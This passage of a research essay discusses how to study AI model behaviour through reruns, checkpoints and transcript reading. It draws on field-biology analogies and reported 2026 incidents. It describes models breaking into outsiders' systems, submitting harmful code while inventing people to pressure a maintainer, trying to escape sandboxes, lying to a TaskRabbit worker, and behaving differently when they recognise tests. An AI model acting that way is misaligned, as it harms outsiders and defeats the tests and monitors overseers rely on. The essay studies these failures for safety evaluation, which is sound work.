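Anthropic describes several limits of the reruns. The outside systems were no longer available, and nobody would have wanted the model to attack them again, so another Claude model simulated their replies to the model's tool calls. Evidence inserted into a transcript may not have fitted the rest of it. Language models also classified most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check them all by hand. The researchers trust comparisons between two versions of a transcript more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually misjudge both versions in the same way.

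A rerun from the middle also includes whatever the model has already done. If the transcript contains 60 reckless actions, the 61st may be reckless partly because it continues the pattern. This becomes a bigger problem when researchers hand one model's transcript to another, since the second model can look cautious or reckless depending on whose transcript it continues. Claude Opus 5 never went ahead when it took over at the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, but it nearly always did when it took over from the research model just before that model began attacking its neighbours.

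The researchers therefore rebuilt the situation from scratch, with an impossible security exercise on a simulated internet and an AI auditor playing the rest of the world. They counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models did so much less often, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but they were no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, at 21% and 22%. The models ranked differently in another re-creation, which tested whether they would try to escape a sealed environment during ordinary programming work. Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

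Anthropic doubts that the rates would hold outside the simulation. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often ordinary work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The models also did severe harm only in runs where they wrote that something about the situation was fake, and this time they were correct. A model that harms simulated people because it recognises a clumsy simulation is less worrying than one that convinces itself that real people are simulated. Researchers can't easily distinguish the two using a re-creation that is visibly artificial.

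None of this explains why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than its relatives. To investigate that, the researchers took a copy of the model saved partway through training and continued training it with more exercises that reward a model for respecting its limits, for instance by admitting that a task is impossible. The saved copy had averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. The finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8. The experiment resembles reviving bacteria from Lenski's freezer, but there was only one continuation of each kind, so luck in training may account for some of the difference. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left early versions of those exercises out of Mythos 5's training, though it found no single root cause.

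### A second incident and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. It had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did in such tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

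Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs weren't independent, so 21% would be a misleading rate. One copy left public messages with advice for other copies working on the same challenge, and later copies found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions also belonged to one long line of activity. Naturalists have a similar difficulty when a young chimpanzee copies its mother, because they can't count the behaviour as two separate discoveries.

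AISI was more careful than Anthropic about what the model believed. In August it said it couldn't yet tell when, or how far, the model had understood that its actions were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the later investigation as an attempt to learn how the model's own failings, as distinct from the test's security, had contributed to the incident.

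In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the transcript just before the model submitted its code and produced the usual compaction summary. They edited the summary so that it read as if the model had already learned that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Some copies continued the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, and others answered questions about the task.

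It took about four edits before most answers said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. After a further section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that developers would normally put such a rule in the instructions rather than in the model's own summary.

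This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the original plan. The two teams replayed different attacks, but the position of the statement may also matter. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while the British team edited a summary that was soon followed by newer turns. Anthropic's experiment with scope reminders suggests that an instruction has less effect within a few turns. Nobody has tested this directly by moving the same sentence between the two positions in the same transcript.

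Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it wrote more often that it might be in a test of its conduct.

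Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. It made more of these bad arguments than any other model, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The team calls this "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task. But the maintainer was human, so arguments that the maintainer was human were more likely to be sound. Repeating the exercise with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model reasons just as badly when the convenient answer is true.

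They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind. Four of the models also appear in Anthropic's re-creation.

| Model | At least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 is by far the worst in both sets of results, but the rates for the two newest models differ between the sets by a factor of 30 or more. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including inventing a false identity, and the two teams wrote different scenarios. If only one team had published, its rates could have looked authoritative.

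The improvement after Mythos 5 may reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether those models have become better behaved or better at noticing tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises a different difficulty. It tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were made up.

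Developers and testers both have a stake in how these incidents look, since Anthropic was assessing its own product and AISI its own test. The two organisations shared findings and published separately on the same day in October. In its assessment of the British incident, Anthropic attributed severe overreach and dishonesty to Mythos 5 (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). By then, Anthropic had published the transcript of its own Mythos 5 incident and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to other transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

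### What nobody had thought to test

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested its behaviour and found it "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8's. AISI knew models misbehaved in security exercises, because every model in an earlier analysis had sometimes tried to cheat. But it hadn't expected open internet access to lead a model to deceive real people. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the rules. If Anthropic's researchers had thought of such an exercise, they could have built it at any time and run it thousands of times.

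The scenarios were devised only after the real incidents had happened by accident, and they are now part of Anthropic's routine testing before release. AISI ran its own re-creation on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, and found more unsanctioned attacks than with earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

The incidents were found through fairly ordinary monitoring. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and the people running the test began reading the transcript within minutes. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 old transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It then filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched and found nothing else as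 serious, though this search would miss misconduct that left no such signs.

By then, Anthropic's staff had found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its own target, tried to abandon the task but failed because the command for giving up didn't work, and then broken into an outsider's system. The staff came across the incident in August while gathering transcripts to send to METR.

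## What cannot be copied or reset?

Suppose the model that deleted the failing test had first emailed a programmer to ask whether the test still mattered, and he had replied that it didn't. The researcher can return the model to the moment before it sent the email, but not the programmer, who has already read the question, answered it and perhaps fixed the test himself.

### People and websites

A researcher can reuse recorded replies from the outside world as long as the model does what it did in the original run. If it sends the same email, she can give it the same reply. But if it words the email differently or opens a page it didn't open before, she has no recorded response to give it. She then has to end the rerun or find a substitute for the outside world. Files and programs on the model's own machine are a smaller problem, because she can save the whole machine and start it again from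 that point.

Another language model usually stands in for whatever cannot be copied. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the British security incident, the simulator's output was only a guess wherever the original transcripts left something out. Nobody knows what the maintainer of the software project would have done if a rerun had sent him a more persuasive message. In Anthropic's incident, one of the firms that installed the model's harmful software happened to leak its login details. In a rerun, whether such an accident happens depends on the simulator. Reruns are therefore better evidence of what a model will try than of how much damage would follow.

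A model may also recognise a simulation from the simulator's writing style. Anthropic uses a language model to write the messages from its simulated people, and points out that they may read that way. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. In their separate set of invented scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its tool results were fabricated in 24% of runs, and every other model except Astra did so in fewer than 10%. Such remarks had become more common with each of OpenAI's last three models, so a simulator that is good enough now may soon be inadequate for newer models.

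### Training runs

Retraining a leading model would cost far more than answering most questions about it is worth. Instead, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for biased reasoning at three points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On a scale where 10 is the most biased, its average score fell from about 4.4 early on to 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. Tests like these show when a behavior changed but not why, because the model was learning many other things at the same time.

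Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers publish their checkpoints. OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2, has checkpoints from every stage of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* used them to find when the model starts to mention that it might be in a test. The researchers gave each checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight version the same 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests, eight times each. Another model searched the chains of thought for mentions of being tested.

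At the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text, only about 1.2% of the chains contained one. The rate was much higher during the next stage, in which the model imitates example answers, and fell sharply after a stage that trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. It rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average between the first and last of ten checkpoints.

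Because AI2 also publishes training data, the researchers could look for the cause. They found 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both of the middle stages. Another company's model had written the example answers, and 21% of the reasoning in them mentioned a possible test. OLMo 3 probably picked up the habit by imitating these answers.

The later fall is harder to explain. In the data for that stage, 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. The researchers suggested that the remarks became rarer because 8% is well below 21%. A reader objected that this kind of training depends on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so it should have made the remarks more common. The objection seems right, at least for the simple case the reader worked through, and it leaves the fall unexplained.

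A second study of the same family makes the fall itself less certain. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each and had a different model judge the output.

| Stage of OLMo 3 | Output with any sign of awareness, 7 billion weights | Output with any sign of awareness, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
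| After pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After imitating example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After learning to prefer better answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Both studies found a large rise when the model began to imitate examples. But here only the smaller model showed a fall at the next stage, so the fall may depend on the prompts or the judge. Each model size also had only one training run, so chance in training may have contributed.

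When training data is open, outsiders can fill gaps in the record of a model's training. The habit first rose somewhere between the end of pretraining and step 1,000 of the next stage. In *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a group called cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of that stage with the same data in the same order, saving a copy of the model every 25 steps. Palaeontologists can't recreate animals missing from the fossil record in this way. Still, the researchers who traced the habit doubt that their results carry over to leading models, whose training is quite different.

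### Retired models and museum specimens

Even a finished model may not be available for long. Companies retire old models to make room for new ones, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers then lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". An interim report from the OLMo 3 project noted that the judge model had become unavailable partway through and that others had replaced it, which made some comparisons unreliable. The published results used one judge throughout.

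Outsiders may be unable to check a finding even while the model is still available. Companies often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full reasoning of every model they tested, and they considered this crucial to understanding the incident. A university laboratory with an ordinary account could send the same prompts but would not see the full reasoning.

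A zoologist who names a species normally designates one specimen, the holotype, to fix what the name refers to, and a museum keeps it. Later zoologists who doubt the description can examine the specimen, perhaps with methods that didn't exist when it was collected. If the specimen is lost, only the description remains. Ernst Stromer named the dinosaur *Spinosaurus* in 1915 from bones found in Egypt. British bombs destroyed the bones in Munich in 1944, and for decades palaeontologists relied heavily on his text and drawings. Researchers who can no longer run a retired model must similarly rely on its published transcripts.

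In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model that sees significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires and write a report on it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number, as Häggström notes in *On model weight preservation*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise as going further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but thought much remained to be done about access to old models.

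Stored weights have one advantage over a museum specimen: the model can run again and do everything it used to do, provided someone has also kept the software and standing instructions that went with it. But a museum normally lets qualified visitors examine its type specimens. Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights preserves the chance of checking old findings, but outsiders can't do so until the company makes past models public again, which it hopes to do at some point. The promise also depends on the company's survival. Botanists guard against such losses by sending duplicates of the same plant to several collections. After a fire destroyed much of Berlin's herbarium in 1943, some of those duplicates became the reference specimens. A model with published weights has the same protection, since anyone can keep a copy.

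### Private conversations

People who use a model often write to it about their health, their work and their families. Companies can't simply publish these conversations, and they have good reason to limit what their own staff read.

*Values in the Wild*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, examined 700,000 private conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. To avoid having people read them one by one, the researchers had a Claude model pick out the values expressed in the replies, and they worked with grouped results that left out personal details. About 308,000 of the conversations called for judgement, and in these the model found 3,307 different values. The values varied with the subject. For example, Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships.

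Most of the values were ones that Anthropic wanted, but there were also small clusters such as "dominance" and "amorality". The researchers thought that the users in those conversations had probably found ways around the model's training. Someone testing a model before release can try only the tricks she can think of, whereas the logs contain the ones that people use. The drawback of the privacy method is that one Claude model was interpreting the replies of another, and an outsider who doubts a label can't read the conversation behind it.

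OpenAI reruns real conversations to test a model before release. It takes recent conversations, removes the older model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. It then searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how common each kind will be. After the release, it can check these estimates by measuring the same behaviours in real traffic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the method generally did better than traditional tests.

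The new model writes only one reply, so the method can't show how users would respond to it or where the conversation would go. The earlier replies also still come from the older model, which can affect the results. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that when researchers ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, its answer depends partly on which model wrote the transcript. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect, which accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation each time. The problem is probably smaller for OpenAI, whose old and new models have more in common than models from different companies.

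Outsiders could try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI says to expect a poor match with private traffic, because people may not share their more sensitive conversations and because they use AI differently now than they did a few years ago. To measure the mismatch, it reran about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five of its models and graded the replies for 19 kinds of problem, using recent private traffic as the standard. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison, because they don't have the private traffic.

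### Subjects that recognise a test

Primatologists can habituate an animal because it remembers their earlier visits. A model that starts each test with an empty context carries nothing over from earlier tests, so repeated testing cannot habituate it.

Animals that have been trapped sometimes avoid traps afterwards, which makes them hard to count accurately. Resetting prevents this problem in a model, because a model that starts from an empty context has no memory of earlier tests. But wariness can also be inherited. If trappers keep removing the boldest animals, the next generation may be warier without ever having seen a trap. Training has a similar effect on every copy of a model, and clearing the context doesn't undo it. OLMo 3 learned to mention tests from examples in its training data. Anthropic suspects that its own models tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are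 unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models up to five yes-or-no questions about each. They chose questions that worked well for each model. A model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated how often a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76% to 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model had the highest result.

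These figures depend on how the researchers ask. A fixed set of questions that suited one model could make another look less perceptive than it was. The figures also depend on where the real conversations come from. All six models in one comparison rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so including many of those transcripts among the real conversations makes tests look easier to spot.

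A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted. Mythos 5 seldom wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as an alignment test. Models have also become more likely to say they are being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models.

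Researchers can also read a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes, but the results can be hard to interpret. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open models they studied, the probe could separate test questions from ordinary conversations at some layer. But it was almost useless for predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and in most of the models a random direction did about as well. One possible reason is that the probe was detecting the standard layout that test questions tend to have. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes of this kind responded overwhelmingly to that layout and failed on free-form prompts.

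### Reducing awareness

Steering gives more direct evidence that awareness affects behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from internal features associated with fake content. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The talk also reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. The speaker thought the cause was still uncertain, and it is, because the features linked to fake content may also affect suspicion or caution in general. But if the results hold, scores from ordinary safety tests overstate how safely models behave.

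Runs without steering provide similar evidence. The company Goodfire and UK AISI found that open models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in runs where they mentioned a test. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, because an obviously harmful request makes both a refusal and a remark about testing more likely. The OLMo 3 study, which builds on this work, therefore compared runs of the same prompt. The gap seemed to widen during reinforcement learning, though it varied a lot between checkpoints.

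Suppressing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of label to their code more often when the context looked like a test. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in test-like contexts, and a smaller one used them 65 points more often. The models were trained to behave this way, so the results don't measure how common the problem is, but they show that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

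*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates cases where a model thinks someone is testing its abilities from cases where it thinks someone is testing its safety. A fix may reduce the total number of remarks about being tested while leaving those about safety tests as common as before.

Researchers can also make the test more realistic without changing the model. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI built a simulated workplace where a model acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company. To check the simulation, the researchers used it to rerun tasks that AISI staff had given to a coding assistant, then asked models to distinguish the results from the original sessions. The models couldn't do so reliably. But they could still identify the alignment tests, so the tasks in those tests must have given them away. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise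 found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

UK AISI later expanded the tests to 297 scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). None of the four Claude models it tested sabotaged it unprompted. When asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and AISI says it can't rule out that this affected how they behaved.

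### More field work or better tests

Some researchers conclude that tests can no longer be trusted on their own. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* calls the problem alignment's version of the observer effect and argues that nobody yet has the methods to deal with it. The FAR.AI talk warns that attempts to fix it may only make awareness harder to detect. These researchers think developers need to watch models in real use, because that is the behaviour developers want to know about and there is no test for the model to recognise.

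Others think better experiments will be enough. Ivanov, who designs such tests, reports making some that models can't distinguish from real traffic. He argues that it doesn't much matter if models then always suspect a test, as long as they behave the same way in tests and real use.

A model that treats real use as a test can do real harm. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real companies while describing the internet as a simulation. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, and worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake.

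The case for field work is strong for everyday behaviour, because companies have millions of real conversations to draw on and OpenAI's method lets them use these before a release. But a developer can't responsibly wait for sabotage of safety research to turn up in the logs, and replaying ordinary conversations will seldom create an opportunity for it, so tests are the only way to look for it in advance. A real opportunity for sabotage would be just as unusual as an invented one, though, and a model might take it for a test. Developers therefore also have to monitor models after release, including in their own offices.

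## Which habits of the naturalist are still needed?

Field biologists watch for a long time before they choose a hypothesis. They describe dull behaviour as well as striking behaviour, date their notes, learn the animal's habitat, are cautious in explaining what it does, and try not to disturb it. A researcher can copy a language model and return it to an earlier state, so she has to ask whether the problem behind each habit still exists.

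### Waiting and noticing

Konrad Lorenz wanted scientists to observe an animal before forming any hypothesis about it, because people who start with a hypothesis tend to see whatever supports it. He also thought nobody could design a sensible experiment without already knowing most of what the animal does. He admired the ornithologist Margaret Nice, and wrote in a letter that people should know every animal as she did before experimenting on it.

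An observer who hasn't yet settled on an explanation will find it easier to notice what doesn't fit. Critics doubted that anyone can watch without any expectations, and they were probably right. A review of Niko Tinbergen's papers in The New York Review of Books argued that it takes imaginative guesswork to see a pattern of behaviour at all, and others accused Lorenz of choosing examples to fit principles he already held.

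Patient watching means waiting for something to happen and noticing it when it does, and easy reruns mostly help with the waiting. Janmaat (2019), in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, gives the example of testing whether an animal can find new short cuts. An experimenter can put the animal somewhere unfamiliar, but a field observer has to wait until it moves to a new area on its own, and even then it may just be following its companions. If a model deletes a failing test once in a thousand runs, a researcher can run it several thousand times and have several deletions to read by the afternoon. She still has to wait for situations that nobody has thought to stage, like those behind the incidents of summer 2026.

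A researcher still has to notice unexpected behavior herself, however many times she reruns a model. Suppose she runs the same text a thousand times and counts only deletions. She will get an excellent estimate of the deletion rate, but if the model also tends to report that all tests passed when it hasn't run them, she won't find out.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, chose to begin by watching. They put 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring for thirty hours each. The agents had no task, only a file that described them as curious and easily bored. Every hour the program cleared the agent's context and restored the island, but the agent kept its own notes. The researchers replayed the recordings and listed the agents' activities, including stacking cubes, laying out constellations and bowling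 with the rock.

Cloos and colleagues also noticed that the agents wrote down techniques. Twelve of the 13 recorded a way of combining a jump with a move to reach high ground, and the other never stood on a raised platform. The notes might have helped the agents keep the skill from one hour to the next, or the agents might only have been describing what they would have done anyway. To find out, the researchers deleted the notes about a technique and gave the agents a task that required it. The agents did worse on that task in particular. Deleting a false belief that an agent had recorded improved its performance.

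Nobody could have planned these edits, because the agents worked out the techniques during the runs. Some agents found a technique that the simulator's designers hadn't known was possible.

### Describing the ordinary

In a 1971 lecture to physiologists in Munich, published as *The fashionable fallacy of dispensing with description* (Lorenz, 1973), Lorenz defended plain description against scientists who thought that only measurement counted. Tinbergen (1963), in *On aims and methods of Ethology*, had already called contempt for simple observation "a lethal trait in any science", a warning that Janmaat repeats. Both men accepted the use of numbers. Lorenz thought that hypotheses eventually needed a quantitative check, but he wanted scientists to collect and sort descriptions before looking for general laws.

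Field notes that contain only striking events don't show how unusual those events were, and whatever the observer left out is lost. With a transcript, the researcher can largely recover the ordinary behaviour she ignored at the time. But somebody still has to read the ordinary parts and decide what to count before she can tell how unusual the striking events were.

Research on ape language shows how a full record can change a study's conclusions. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught signs to chimpanzees and a gorilla. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), the researchers noted the most impressive feats without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and Nim's trainers. When he studied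 the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

Terrace overturned the claims by observing more thoroughly than his colleagues had. A single good anecdote about Nim would have fitted either view, so he had to study the tedious exchanges to find out where the signs came from.

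A full record also makes it easier to see what a subject doesn't do. Janmaat advises field workers to ask what animals fail to find, what they never do and what they do only under certain conditions. Absences are easy to miss because there is no event to notice. In the island study, the agent that stayed on low ground stood out only because the researchers had complete records of where all 13 agents had been.

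### Reading 6,390 transcripts

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes what staff at the UK AI Security Institute found when they read the transcripts behind a set of test scores. Nine models from two unnamed developers, A and B, had attempted each of 71 hacking exercises ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, so their particular faults are out of date, but the way the staff found them is still instructive.

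The scores alone looked straightforward. Newer models solved more exercises, and the best solved 55% of them at least once. The staff then read a sample of failed attempts at ten exercises, without a fixed list of things to look for, and followed up on what they noticed with counts.

| What staff noticed | How they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Model B4 refused to do the exercises. | They measured transcript lengths and searched for stock phrases. | About 30% of its attempts consisted almost entirely of refusals. |
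| A1, B2 and B3 wrote long messages giving up. | They plotted message length and tool use for ten unsolved exercises. | Long messages became more common as attempts went on, and tool use tended to stop where they appeared. |
| A1 used emotional language and idioms. | They had another model label the messages. | About 30% of A1's messages did so, and no other model used emotional language. |
| Some models seldom used their reasoning mode. | They counted tokens. | Developer A's reasoning models hardly used it, although staff had set it to "high". |

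B4's refusals matter most for the scores. It typed them into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate counts each of those attempts as a failure to solve the exercise. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve exercises it had never tried. Someone who looked only at the scores could not have distinguished refusal from inability, however many more attempts B4 made under the same conditions.

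The staff called the second pattern "task resignation". In one example, A1 addressed the user as "My dearest friend" and explained at length that the obstacle was insurmountable. The plots support the link between long messages and not using tools, but they don't show whether writing the farewell made the model stop or whether it had already run out of ideas. A researcher could test this by rerunning the model from just before the farewell, preventing it from writing the message, and counting how often it starts using its tools again.

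### The cost of attention

Rerunning a language model may take little computing, but reading the results takes a long time. Many of the institute's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. If every transcript had 10,000, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes for each and about 4,260 hours for the whole set, which is more than two years of full-time work. Another thousand reruns of that length would add four months.

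Unlike field biologists, who saw too few events, researchers who can easily rerun a model have more transcripts than they can read closely. Altmann's sampling rules therefore still apply to choosing what to read, even though the program has recorded everything. Someone who opens whichever transcripts look interesting is doing ad libitum sampling. The institute's staff read only failures at first, so they could easily have missed a model that succeeded by cheating. They acknowledge that they should have had a procedure for choosing transcripts and for recording when a feature was absent as well as present. Choosing transcripts at random reduces bias, but the reader can still miss rare behaviours. Someone who reads 50 random transcripts has a 39% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in a hundred, and a 5% chance if it occurs in one in a thousand.

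Language models can do some of the reading. The institute had GPT-4.1 check every message a model wrote for one statement at a time, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", or anything equivalent. Checking 90 long transcripts cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, the whole set would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, or less if the successful attempts were shorter. These scanners can recognise a refusal in many wordings and measure how much of a transcript consists of refusals, which a keyword search can't do reliably.

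But the scanners processed each message separately, so they couldn't detect that A4 kept switching back and forth between approaches, which the human readers had noticed. They also didn't cover the chain of thought or the tool calls. The staff had tried running the scanner on whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable, and the staff only spot-checked its labels. Above all, a scanner checked only for a statement that somebody had chosen, so it could measure A1's emotional language only because a person had already found it odd.

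*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of agents, uses a more open-ended automated reader. A language model called the "AI Anthropologist" reads the logs afterwards and describes what is new or interesting in ordinary English. It can't affect the agents, and it can suggest patterns that nobody had listed. However, what counts as interesting depends on the observer, as *TerraLingua* acknowledges. An automated reader may also accept the same bad arguments as the model it is reading, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. It therefore makes sense for people to read a random sample as well as whatever the automated reader picks out, because only the random sample can show them what the automated reader misses.

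### Records that somebody else can use

Naturalists date their notes and keep specimens because memory is unreliable and others will want to check their claims. Reruns make this habit more valuable, since a researcher can rerun a context only if she saved it.

One of the best-known stories about AI deception is hard to assess because there is no full public record. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. OpenAI never released the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie. With the full text and the same model, they could have removed the researcher's suggestions one by one and checked whether the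 model still lied.

A saved transcript can still lack information that other researchers need. The AI Security Institute withheld the models' names and the exact standing instructions because it saw a small risk that publishing the instructions would spoil future tests. Its reasons may be good, but a transcript without these details is hard to use, like a museum specimen with no species on its label. The program also doesn't save what happened outside the run, such as why the researcher picked this transcript or which prompts she gave up on. Researchers still need to record those things in a dated notebook, especially since companies change and retire models.

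### Knowing the habitat

Researchers once thought that gibbons couldn't use tools, because the animals ignored the ones placed on the ground. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are better suited to swinging than to picking things up off a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Asterisk compares this with GPT-3, which often failed mathematical word problems until people added "Let's think step by step", which got it to write out its working. Academics and amateurs both discovered versions of this trick by playing with the model. Rerunning the original question a thousand times would have measured precisely how often GPT-3 failed when asked that way, but it wouldn't have shown them that a different prompt could help.

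Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests designed for humans can mislead in either direction. A model may fail a task because the format doesn't suit it, or pass because the test assumes a human limitation that the model doesn't have.

A model's habitat is the text and rewards that shaped it in training and the settings where people use it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists training history, safety tuning, tools, memory and standing instructions among the things that can change how a model comes across. Reruns through a bare connection would miss some of these effects, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently in a user's logged-in account, where the service may draw on earlier conversations.

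Habitat can reverse a result as well as weaken it. Janmaat describes guppies from streams with many predators, which aged later than other guppies in the laboratory but earlier in the wild. Living among predators had reduced their investment in immune defences, which did them no harm in parasite-free laboratory tanks. Testing more guppies in more tanks would have kept confirming the laboratory result, so biologists had to study the fish in streams to see what was wrong with it.

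This habit is as necessary as ever, but in one way it is harder to keep with a language model. A primatologist can walk through the forest, but a researcher outside the company that built the model usually can't see the training data or ordinary users' conversations. Even someone inside could read only a tiny part of either.

### Restraint in explanation

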